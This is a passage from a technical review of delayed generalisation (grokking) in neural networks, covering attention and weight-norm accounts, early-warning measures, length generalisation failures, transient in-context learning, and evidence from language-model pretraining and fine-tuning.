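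2. The attention gradient almost vanishes, and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights.
3. The weights become too small to sustain the memorised answers. Training loss rises slightly, the attention gradient returns, and attention moves to the informative positions.
4. Attention passes the threshold while the weight norm is in a suitable range, and test accuracy jumps.

The second phase accounts for most of the delay, and its estimated length is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, as in the weight-norm laws. Hidajat and colleagues derive this estimate from an inequality that limits how large the weights can still be after a given time. The inequality shows by when the norm must have fallen far enough but does not rule out an earlier fall, so the estimate is not a minimum, although they call it one.

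In experiments on addition modulo 113, the attention gradient spiked during memorisation and then dropped by orders of magnitude. Attention settled on the two numbers being added before test accuracy rose, as the theory predicts.

A 400-fold smaller gradient need not make the weights move 400 times more slowly, because these experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. The small error also weakens the gradient for the feed-forward network as well as for attention.

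Transformers can also take a long time to learn where to attend when there is nothing to memorise. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes transformers that receive new examples at every step, so that training and test accuracy are nearly identical. Their attention still improved gradually during a long plateau, before the loss suddenly dropped. Memorisation therefore can't be the only cause of plateaus, though it may lengthen them.

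### Steering attention to the right positions

If a weak gradient causes the delay, supplying another one should shorten it. Hidajat and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

$$L+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha^*\Vert\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha^*$ divides attention equally among the informative positions, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's attention is from that target, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient for each attention score is $\beta(\alpha_j-\alpha_j^*)$. When attention is spread evenly, this gradient is $-0.3\beta$ for each of the two numbers, however small the loss has become.

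Stronger penalties shortened the delay before generalisation, which was roughly proportional to $1/\beta$ until it reached a minimum. A short penalty early in training worked almost as well as a permanent one.

To use this penalty, the experimenter has to know the correct positions, which the network is supposed to discover itself on most tasks. Copying the attention pattern of a trained network gave nearly the same speed-up, but that network has to be trained first. Penalties that only encourage concentrated attention can be used without knowing the positions, but they helped less.

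Another set of runs was designed to separate the effect of attention from that of weight norm. With the norm controlled and attention forced onto the uninformative positions, test accuracy stayed at chance. This was almost inevitable, because a network that attends only to the start marker and the two signs receives the same input for every problem. With attention on the correct positions and the norm uncontrolled, accuracy improved but did not become perfect. Networks generalised fully only with both correct attention and norm control. It is unclear how the norm was matched, because the main text describes rescaling the feed-forward weights after every step, while the appendix describes a penalty on the weights that compute attention scores.

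When Hidajat and colleagues fixed attention on the correct positions, the rest of the network generalised far earlier than in an ordinary run. This simpler control is the best evidence that learning where to attend takes up much of the delay.

### Embeddings with the right structure

Late generalisation also occurs in networks without attention. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied a toy network that represents each number by a learned vector, called an embedding. The network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, which gives the answer.

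Suppose the training set includes 6 + 8 and the network has learned to answer 14. If the embeddings satisfy

$$E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8,$$

the decoder receives exactly the same vector for 5 + 9, so it answers 14 there too, even if it has never seen that problem. The four embeddings form a parallelogram.

Training can produce this arrangement. If both problems are in the training set, the decoder must answer 14 to both. If the decoder never gives two different inputs the same output, the two embedding sums must be equal. Each such pair of training problems adds an equation that the embeddings must satisfy. With enough equations, the embeddings must lie at equal intervals along a line, and the network then answers every unseen addition problem correctly.

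For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that once the training set contains about 40% of all problems, it is likely to determine how the embeddings are arranged. The trained networks behaved accordingly. Below that share, the arrangement usually remains undetermined, so longer training doesn't help. Above it, adding data makes the arrangement form faster. Liu and colleagues also predicted accuracy from the embeddings alone, and their predictions closely matched the measured values.

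In the toy network, the structure directly explains the correct answers. In a transformer trained on modular addition, ordered embeddings and generalisation appeared together, which is weaker evidence that the structure explains the answers there too. The toy network could generalise promptly, late or not at all, depending on the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay. As in the attention account, the later part of the network can fit the training answers before the earlier part supplies a useful representation.

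### Rank falls after generalisation has begun

Many other properties of the network change around the time it generalises, and some researchers have proposed that a pressure towards simpler, low-rank weights causes the generalisation. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tested this in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97.

Like Truong, they measured effective rank. If $q_i$ is the share of a weight matrix's total strength that lies in direction $i$, the effective rank is

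$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\right).$$

Eight equally strong directions give 8. Two directions with shares of 75% and 25% give about 1.75.

All 29 networks that generalised had memorised the training set within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. The effective rank of the feed-forward network's input weights fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, however late that was. The timing of the fall is therefore tied to generalisation rather than memorisation.

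On average, the fall in effective rank began about 1,900 steps before the crossing, by which time test accuracy had usually started to rise, and 63% of the fall came after the crossing. From step 4,000 to the end, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that generalised and by 15–23% in seven that memorised without generalising. Only one of those seven is a like-for-like comparison, because the other six had weaker weight decay.

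Timing alone can't settle the matter, so Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank from the start of training. They wrote a weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which limits its rank to their shared dimension. Writing a matrix this way alters training even without a cap, so they used an uncapped product as the control. The mean steps below are restricted means calculated from their results, with a limit of 25,000 steps:

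| Maximum rank | Feed-forward input weights: successes | Mean steps | Embeddings: successes | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 23,150 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 18,050 | 4 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 19,850 | 0 of 5 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 22,500 | 0 of 5 | 25,000 |

No cap on rank brought generalisation forward, although the four successful runs with embeddings capped at rank 24 averaged 16,312 steps when counted alone. The caps mostly allowed enough directions for the final solution, which uses about 13 in the input weights and 8 in the embeddings. A network apparently needs more directions to find the solution than to represent it. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a sign of grokking and not its cause. Their experiment supports this for low rank imposed from the start, but leaves open whether removing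 directions midway through training would help.

The result also depends on how directions are counted. In a feed-forward network, the number needed to preserve 99% of test accuracy fell from 110 to 65 after generalisation, but the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% stayed at about 122. The margin between correct and wrong answers had grown, so a rougher approximation of the weights could still produce the correct answers. In the transformer, the stricter, output-based count did fall, from 27–53 directions per matrix before the transition to 8–13 at the end.

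### Can geometry give an early warning?

A property that isn't a cause could still be useful if it reliably changed before accuracy did. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes the ratio

$$\mathrm{ILDR}=\frac{\text{mean squared distance between class centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own centre}},$$

where a class contains all the problems with the same answer. It uses the vectors just before the output step, on held-out examples. A warning is triggered when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

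On multiplication modulo 97, the warning came an average of 950 steps before validation accuracy reached 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 across eight seeds. This is a sizeable lead, since the runs crossed that threshold at 4,200 to 5,900 steps. But accuracy may already be climbing when the warning comes. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the warning ranged from 7% to 99%, and was about a third in three of them, compared with a chance level of 1%. Watching for accuracy to rise above chance might have given a similar warning, and the ratio also needs labelled held-out examples.

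The lead also varied greatly between settings. It was 14,800 steps in one run on combining rearrangements of five objects. The warning came 500 steps after the crossing when the training set contained 40% of the multiplication table, and at the crossing when it contained 50%. Golwala attributes the lack of a lead to the two changes happening together when data are plentiful. But these networks crossed at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the method needs a baseline from step 3,000, so it could hardly have warned earlier.

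The study's most serious gap is that it included no control runs known never to generalise, so the warning's false-alarm rate is unknown. Golwala did change the timing of generalisation by altering the learning rate or weight decay when the warning came, but did not test the same changes at other times. The result therefore doesn't show that these changes have a different effect when made at the warning.

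Such measures are prone to false alarms. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how closely transformers' embeddings followed simple repeating waves, a pattern typical of networks that have learned modular addition. This signal rose before nearly every successful transition, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never generalised.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made the same point with small language models that learn to continue repeated sequences. An attention head that attends to the previous token normally forms before the copying ability, and its appearance gave a median warning of 975 steps across 30 seeds. It gave no false alarms in ten control runs without repetition. When Howe changed the artificial language so that attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the head appeared in all ten runs where the copying ability could not develop.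 Requiring a second signal at the same time removed these false alarms.

The choice of runs can also inflate the lead. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a median lead of 1,068 steps for true-positive alarms only, but 574 steps for all grokking runs with an alarm. The test included only five grokking runs.

A signal can appear before generalisation on one task and after it on another. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* examines how strongly weight changes follow a single direction. This concentration weakened before generalisation on a bracket task but after it on a task of translating commands into actions. Another measure, how much the weights depend on the order of two training batches, rose before generalisation on both tasks.

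### From held-out examples to shifted ones

Nearly all of these findings about grokking concern the ID delay. Liu and colleagues, Mehendale and Chopra, and Golwala tested only held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The command task in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* also used a random split. Researchers have compared OOD accuracy with tree-structuredness and with the clustering of bridge entities, but not with effective rank or Golwala's ratio.

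In their one test under distribution shift, Hidajat and colleagues trained networks on sequences of six tokens and tested them on sequences of 10, 20 and 50. Networks trained with the attention penalty handled the longer sequences better than ordinary ones, though still imperfectly at the greatest lengths. This is evidence that correct attention helps under a shift, but the test did not measure how long OOD generalisation is delayed.

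The suppressed gradient could plausibly contribute to the delay in generalisation. A network that follows MOVE-FIRST already answers its training questions correctly, so those questions produce little gradient towards attending to the main verb's auxiliary. However, a language model must also predict the words of the statements, which it can never do with certainty, so it keeps making errors, some of which depend on sentence structure. That would fit Ahuja and colleagues' finding that networks generalised most consistently when they had to predict the whole sequence, although nobody has measured the attention gradient in those runs.

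An ordinary transformer would not get better at unfamiliar second hops when such a plateau ends, because the copies it lacks have no effect on the training loss.

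## When longer training fails to help or does harm

Longer training often fails to help when the shift is to longer inputs, unlike on grammar and two-hop tasks, where accuracy on shifted examples rises late in training. Accuracy on long inputs can peak early and then decline as training continues.

### Accuracy on long texts peaks and then falls

In October 2026, Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 400 million weights on texts of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 40 billion tokens, or about 80,000 steps. During training, they tested the models on texts two to four times as long, using RULER, a benchmark in which a model has to find and use information in a long text.

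| Training method | Best step | RULER score (best with weight decay = 1) | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 12,000–28,000 | 1 | Declines severely |
| No weight decay | 44,000 | 1.55 | Falls to almost half its peak |
| Dropout, no weight decay | Not stated | About 2.5 at step 44,000 | Declines much less |

These curves show the best of three seeds for each method, chosen by the same RULER score, so a typical run did worse.

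The curves cover only the longer texts, so they don't show whether accuracy at the training length stayed constant. But the decline was not a general loss of ability. In one comparison, a model trained with weight decay scored 40% at the training length, 3% at twice that length and almost 0% at four times. With dropout, the scores were 44%, 35% and 12%.

### Why the position of dropout matters

Dropout sets a random share $p$ of the values inside a network to zero at each training step and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average the same. It is off when the network is in use. Many transformers apply it to the output of each attention or feed-forward operation before adding that output to a running total. The next operation normalises the total by dividing it by its root mean square.

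Dropout in this position raises the mean square of the total but not its mean. During training, the normalised values therefore have a smaller mean than they will have in use, by a factor of about

$$c=\left(1+\frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the mean square of the latest output divided by that of the total. With $p=0.3$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the mean is about 9% too small.

Vasylenko and colleagues instead apply dropout after the normalisation, which removes this mismatch. The version in the table above also corrects most of a similar mismatch in the variance. Dropout in the usual position gave worse results than training with neither dropout nor weight decay on the task of finding a planted item in a long text.

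They also continued training SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights, for about 1,000 steps at its original length of 4,096 tokens, after restricting some of its attention layers to a window of that size. On texts twice as long, it scored 1% on RULER with or without weight decay and 51% with repositioned dropout. However, with repositioned dropout its score at 4,096 tokens fell from 83% to 74%.

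### A hard case for the weight-decay account

Weight decay usually makes generalisation come sooner in small grokking tasks, but here it made the decline come sooner. Circuit efficiency can explain both effects only if handling long texts takes larger weights than handling texts up to the training length. Vasylenko and colleagues did not test whether it does.

There is at least one reason why it might. If an attention head gives a relevant token a score that is higher by $s$ than the scores of $n$ other tokens, that token's share of the attention is

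$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+n}.$$

With $s=12$, the share is 99% among 2,000 other tokens and 95% among 8,000. With $s=9$, the shares are 80% and 50%. Smaller weights could reduce $s$, which would lower the share more on long texts. However, Vasylenko and colleagues found that dropout and a correction for this dilution worked better together than either alone, so dilution is unlikely to be the whole problem.

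The timing loosely fits a process driven by weight decay. With a learning rate of $6\times10^{-4}$ and a decay strength of 0.1, the timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is about 16,700 steps, which is within the range where accuracy peaked. The experiments used only one decay strength, so this could be a coincidence. The later decline without weight decay must have another cause.

### Overfitting to the training length

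Vasylenko and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to the length of their training texts. The idea goes back at least to *Sequence Length is a Domain* (Varis and Bojar, 2021), which reported that transformers can fail on sequences shorter or longer than those in training. Shorter sequences should be easier, so difficulty alone can't explain the failure on them.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, had already found a decline with longer training in a different architecture. They trained an 85-million-weight version of Mamba-2, a recurrent model, on texts of 1,024 tokens. It failed on longer texts only after training on more than about 13 billion tokens, 7.5 times the amount a standard rule recommends for a model of that size.

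A recurrent model compresses everything it has read into a set of numbers called its state. When training texts are short and always start from an empty state, the model reaches only some of the states that long texts would produce. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that with enough training it overfits to these. To test this, they gave models extra training that started from other states, such as the final state of a different text. After 500 steps of this training, models trained on 2,048 tokens could handle texts of 128,000 tokens. This is strong evidence for their explanation because the intervention directly changes the suspected cause.

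A transformer has no such state, so it is less clear what it overfits to. Averaging the weights of ten checkpoints also improved the transformers' scores on long texts, which is consistent with overfitting. But weight decay, also a standard remedy for overfitting, made the results worse. Calling the pattern overfitting describes it well but doesn't explain why some remedies help and others do harm.

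### Adding numbers with 100 digits

Accuracy on longer inputs can also differ widely between random seeds whose in-distribution accuracy looks identical. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. The transformers wrote each number with its last digit first and received markers showing which digits had the same place value.

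Ten networks that used the best method of encoding position were trained on the same data in the same order, but started from different weights. All ten had almost no training loss after 10,000 steps and perfect in-distribution accuracy. At 100 digits, the best scored over 98% and two scored close to zero. Changing only the order of the training data also made a large difference, though some starting weights gave good results with every order.

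Accuracy on long additions often fluctuated during the 50,000 training steps. With some position encodings, it rose suddenly while in-distribution accuracy stayed the same, which is the pattern of delayed generalisation. It generally rose more steadily with the best encoding.

Part of the fluctuation may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. In the networks that generalised, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. If errors were independent across digits, a drop in per-digit accuracy from 99.9% to 99% would lower the score on 100-digit problems from about 90% to 37%.

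Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 made success slightly more likely in these experiments, and dropout of 0.2 made it much less likely. Vasylenko and colleagues found the reverse for both on text. They attribute the harm from dropout to its position in the network. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the addition experiment with transformers, and the position of dropout doesn't explain why the weight decay results differ.

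Networks with 268 million weights did worse than those with 25 million when both used the best position encoding and trained on up to 40 digits. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes growing evidence that neither model size nor the number of training examples is usually decisive.

### Stable at 16 digits, unstable at 32

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers on additions of up to 16 digits and on two related tasks of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. They wanted to know whether the ability to handle 32 digits would transfer to ordinary addition.

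| Digits in the addition | Seen in training | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | In all three tasks | Rises quickly and stays stable |
| 17–32 | Only in the related tasks | Fluctuates widely |
| Above 32 | In none | Stays low |

Results for 17–32 digits also varied considerably across the five seeds. Nothing transferred when the second task was only to copy the first number, so training on longer inputs was not enough on its own.

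The fluctuations may reflect changes in how much of the network the tasks share. In a similar experiment that paired addition with subtraction, Cai and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time at different checkpoints. Transfer was better at checkpoints where the two tasks depended on the same heads. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a network can move towards and away from a shared solution while its accuracy on short additions stays the same.

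### In-context learning that fades

A network can also lose an ability on shifts other than length. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a clear case of this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, where accuracy on the training task stayed perfect.

Each training sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by an image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the final image, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from the sequence, which is in-context learning, or recall it from its weights. The OOD test randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in every sequence, so only copying could beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

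The ability to copy emerged, peaked and then disappeared. Earlier researchers had stopped the same kind of training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so they had seen only the rise. Singh and colleagues continued most of their runs to 50 million steps. Training loss kept falling as the ability faded, so neither training accuracy nor training loss showed the decline.

A separate test measured recall from the weights, using sequences that contained no example of the final character. Accuracy on this test rose slowly as copying declined. Copying declined more gradually in wider networks, which suggests that copying and recall compete for capacity. Singh and colleagues suggest that recall eventually replaces copying because attention never selects the matching example perfectly, so the network can always reduce its loss a little by relying on its weights instead.

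A moderate penalty on large weights preserved copying throughout training, the opposite of weight decay's effect on accuracy on long texts. The researchers conclude that copying needs a smaller weight norm than recall. This would fit the theory of circuit efficiency, but they infer the difference in norm from the penalty's effect, so the result is not an independent test of the theory.

### When in-distribution accuracy falls too

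*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) describes networks that grok and later lose the ability to answer even ordinary held-out examples, although the training set stays the same. The paper calls this anti-grokking. Unlike the loss of in-context learning, it also lowers ID accuracy.

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), a feed-forward network trained without weight decay on 1,000 images of digits reached its highest test accuracy after about 1 million steps. By 10 million steps, accuracy had fallen to about 50%. This is still above the 10% expected by chance for ten digits, although the abstract describes the fall as a collapse to chance. The decline was smaller with some weight decay.

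*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports the same pattern in transformers. On modular addition, average test accuracy fell from 97% after grokking to 68% in the later phase. On Wang and colleagues' two-hop task, accuracy on new in-distribution chains was already declining at 1.5 million steps.

A checkpoint with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy could come from before grokking or from after the collapse. To tell which, Prakash and Martin shuffle the entries of each weight matrix $W$, which has $N$ rows and $M$ columns, and compute the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$. If the entries are well behaved and have variance $\sigma^2$, random matrix theory predicts that almost no eigenvalue will exceed

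$$\lambda_+=\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2.$$

Eigenvalues far above this limit indicate that a few entries are abnormally large. The modular addition network had no such eigenvalues before or during grokking, and an average of about five per matrix after the decline began. The test needs no data, which is useful when only the final checkpoint is available. But some outliers are harmless, and Prakash and Martin did not test the method on networks that lose only their OOD accuracy.

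### Four outcomes

Once ID accuracy is high and stable, OOD accuracy can develop in four ways:

| Outcome | OOD accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrival | Crosses the threshold and stays above it | Looped transformers on two-hop chains |
| Oscillation | Rises and falls repeatedly | Additions of 17–32 digits |
| Rise and fall | Rises, then declines without recovering | Copying labels from the sequence |
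| No arrival | Stays below the threshold until training ends | Additions of more than 32 digits |

The drop from the best accuracy so far makes these definitions more precise:

$$D(t)=\max_{s\le t}A_{\text{OOD}}(s)-A_{\text{OOD}}(t).$$

$D$ stays close to zero after a late arrival. It grows and returns to near zero several times in an oscillating run, and grows without returning in a rise and fall. In a run with no arrival, the best accuracy stays low, so $D$ is not very informative. Averaging a few neighbouring measurements before taking the maximum keeps a value that is high by chance from inflating it.

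The outcome depends on the test and on how long training runs. The same addition networks had oscillating performance on 17–32 digit numbers and never generalised to longer ones. The text models trained without weight decay would have looked successful at 44,000 steps, but their performance fell with further training.

### Telling the outcomes apart before training ends

While OOD accuracy is still flat, it doesn't show whether generalisation will come late or never, so the best evidence comes from inside the network. There is good reason to continue if a subnetwork already follows the right rule, as Ahuja and colleagues found in question formation. If the network lacks facts it needs and training does not reward storing them, as on two-hop chains, that is a good reason to stop or change the design.

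Tests of graded difficulty can also reveal progress. If accuracy is rising at 50 digits but still zero at 90, the network may be extending its range. Such a rise isn't conclusive, since Cai and colleagues saw progress up to 32 digits and almost none beyond.

If accuracy has risen and is now falling, the run may be oscillating or losing the ability permanently. To help tell which, an experimenter can restart training from the last good checkpoint with several different data orders. The run is probably oscillating if most of the copies decline and recover, while a lasting loss is more likely if all of them decline steadily. The experimenter can also test the competing solution separately, as Singh and colleagues did. If recall from the weights rises steadily while copying declines, this suggests that recall is replacing copying rather than that the run is oscillating.

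A model with high accuracy at the end of a run may still lose the ability with further training. If the run stops while accuracy is still high, the time of loss is censored, and the run gives only a lower bound on how long the ability lasts. The experimenter can report how many steps accuracy stayed above the threshold and keep earlier checkpoints in case longer training does harm.

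## Evidence from language-model pretraining and fine-tuning

On small tasks, researchers start timing the ID delay when a network has fitted its training set. Large language models rarely reach that point in pretraining because they usually train on each text only about once. The model has not yet trained on each new batch, so its loss there is nearly the same as its loss on held-out text. Training and validation accuracy therefore stay close, and researchers cannot measure an ID delay in the usual way.

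Training accuracy in language modelling also has no natural ceiling, because nobody can predict the next word of a web page with certainty, whereas a modular division problem has one right answer.

The boundary of the training distribution is unclear too. An experimenter who withholds a type of question from an artificial dataset knows that the network was not trained on it. A web corpus mixes prose, code, mathematics and sometimes the test questions, so the experimenter has to search it to find out what it contains.

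### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used such a search to create a substitute for the missing training and validation sets. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on C4, a large collection of English web text, for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

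For each pair, they extracted a critical phrase, the shortest span that contains the error and the words needed to recognise it. In this example, the two versions are "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either version of its phrase appeared word for word in the text from those 2,000 steps. The exposed pairs stand in for the training set and the unexposed pairs for the validation set.

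The lag is the difference between the times at which the two groups first reach 80% accuracy. Muckatira and colleagues chose 80% because it is well above chance and the models could reach it within 2,000 steps. In the one run where they compared thresholds, accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 90% for three of the five phenomena in the final analysis.

Two groups of pairs can differ in difficulty by chance, which would also produce a lag. To test for this, the researchers randomly divided the same pairs into two groups of the original sizes 1,000 times. If $c$ of these random splits have a lag at least as long as the real one, the p-value is

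$$p=\frac{c+1}{1001}.$$

Six phenomena were eligible for this test. The results are for three 60-million-weight models with different seeds, and a seed counts as significant if $p<0.05$:

| Phenomenon | Example of the contrast | Lag for each seed (steps) | Significant seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | (same rule, second dataset) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
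| Subject–verb agreement 1 | Paula references / Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | the students perform / the student perform | 300, 900, not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | the mushroom went bad / gone bad | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Raising with "there" | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

Five of the six phenomena showed a significant lag in at least two seeds. The six were selected from 67 BLiMP datasets using several filters, including one that removed datasets the model learned almost immediately. Another filter removed four datasets whose unexposed pairs never reached 80%. These censored cases might have had the longest lags, so the table doesn't show how common or how long such lags usually are. But no filter required the exposed pairs to be learned first, so selection doesn't explain the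 direction of the lag.

The random splits show that the division by exposure matters, but not why. Phrases that appear in a sample of web text probably contain more frequent words than phrases that do not, and a model may learn agreement sooner for frequent words whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Comparing pairs with equally frequent words would help separate the effect of exposure from that of word frequency. The measure of exposure is also crude. A phrase counts as exposed even if it first appears after the model has learned to judge the pair correctly, and the ungrammatical "student perform" would match a grammatical sentence such as "This helps the student perform well."

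Changes inside the models fit the idea that learning where to attend takes time. For determiner–noun agreement, the share of one head's attention going from the noun to its determiner rose by 0.81 between step 100 and the step at which the unexposed pairs crossed. But the model's preference for the grammatical sentence grew gradually. On the same phenomenon, the average log-probability difference between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose from −2.34 at step 200 to 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at step 2,000.

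On most phenomena, the smallest model reached the threshold on unexposed pairs sooner than the largest. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces small models to find general patterns earlier. The largest model may simply have learned more slowly because its learning rate was half as high.

### How far this is from an OOD delay

The unexposed pairs crossed 80% accuracy a median of 600 to 1,100 steps after the exposed pairs, depending on the phenomenon. Accuracy on the exposed pairs was still rising when they crossed 80%, so the lag is between two rising curves and does not follow a plateau. In Sheppard and colleagues' modular division run, the in-distribution delay was more than 80 times as long as the longest of these lags.

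The unexposed pairs are also not clearly out of distribution. As Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge, many other training sentences may follow the same grammatical rule. The pairs are therefore more like held-out division problems than like the entire question type that McCoy and colleagues withheld. To find an OOD delay, researchers would need a third group of pairs, such as ones with a construction that never occurs in the corpus. Accuracy on this group would have to rise after accuracy on the ordinary unexposed pairs had levelled off.

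### A claim of grokking in a 7-billion-weight model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports grokking in a much larger model, OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers examined ten evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints.

They counted a training text as memorised from step $t^*$ if its loss $\ell$ met two conditions at every later checkpoint $t$, where $T$ is the last one:

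$$\ell(t)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad|\ell(t)-\ell(T)|\le 0.05.$$

For chemistry texts, Li and colleagues tried values of the loss threshold $\varepsilon$ from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of only $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, for each correct token. A model can reach that loss on text it has never read. Li and colleagues note that the loss may converge on data the model has not yet trained on, which they attribute to the model combining what it has already learned. Their "memorised" texts are therefore not like the stored answers in a memorising circuit.

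To measure generalisation, they tested each checkpoint on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They grouped training texts by the step at which the texts counted as memorised, and test questions by the step from which the model answered them reliably. They then paired groups of texts with groups of questions that had similar content. In all four mathematics pairs they present, accuracy on the test questions rose sharply after the loss on the training texts had levelled off. They call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different groups.

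Grouping questions by when the model learned them is enough to produce the leaps in accuracy. Suppose a model learns to answer ten more questions by each checkpoint until it can answer all 100. Its overall accuracy rises steadily, by ten points at a time, but the accuracy on each group of ten jumps from about zero to 100%. Li and colleagues also focused on texts memorised early, which makes the matching test group more likely to be learned later.

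Muckatira and colleagues raise two further objections. The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it, so the timing may not reflect pretraining alone. They also defined grokking using the training loss, without a validation split. They calculated the loss on separate validation datasets only to see how well it correlated with benchmark accuracy. Without an ID validation curve, it is impossible to tell whether a late benchmark gain follows an ID delay, an OOD delay or neither.

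The study's findings about the experts don't depend on calling the pattern grokking. After the loss on a group of texts had stabilised, texts from the same domain passed through increasingly similar sequences of experts. The sequences for mathematics and code did not become more similar to each other, so texts were not all moving towards the same experts. Similarity within a domain correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or more in all four domains, while training loss correlated with accuracy much less consistently. However, the correlations use at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Almost any quantity that changed steadily over that period would correlate strongly with accuracy.

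### Fine-tuning on mathematics

Fine-tuning resembles the small-task experiments more closely than pretraining does, because it often trains repeatedly on a modest dataset. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Another model had written the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. Training lasted eight epochs of 80 steps each.

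The table gives averages over three seeds for Qwen3-14B-Base. MATH500 tests mathematics, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Step | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Mean length of MMLU-Pro answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 77.8% | 61.8% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 900 |
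| 10 | 79.3% | 61.1% | 42.1% | 59.4% | 700 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 40.8% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 27,300 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 69.5% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 7,400 |
| 160 | 93.4% | 72.8% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 5,700 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 74.2% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 4,100 |

The dip at step 20 is a temporary disruption of both ID and OOD performance. The model had seen only a quarter of the training examples by then, and its mathematics score had fallen too, so ID accuracy had not levelled off. The model could also already do much of what MMLU-Pro tests before fine-tuning began. By step 20, it had apparently learned to produce long reasoning but not yet to finish it. Its average MMLU-Pro answer was close to the limit of 32,768 tokens, so many answers were probably cut off before the model reached a conclusion, which may explain the dip.

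The later part of the run looks more like an OOD delay, but science and mathematics may simply have improved together. Between steps 160 and 640, accuracy rose by 11.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and by only 1.9 on MATH500. However, MATH500 was close to its ceiling, and accuracy on AIME24, a set of harder competition mathematics problems, rose by 10.7 points over the same period, so the model was still getting better at mathematics.

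Whatever the pattern is called, the results from Ren and colleagues suggest that stopping training early can make this kind of fine-tuning appear to generalise worse than it does. Earlier studies had found that it improves mathematics but generalises poorly, and they reproduced that result by training for only one epoch. MATH500 reached 90.5%, but IFEval was 54.3%, about ten points below its level before fine-tuning. In the eight-epoch runs, IFEval passed its starting level only after step 160. The dip and recovery also appeared on several benchmarks when the learning rate stayed constant, so they don't depend on its gradual decay.

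### Conditions for recovery, and what got worse

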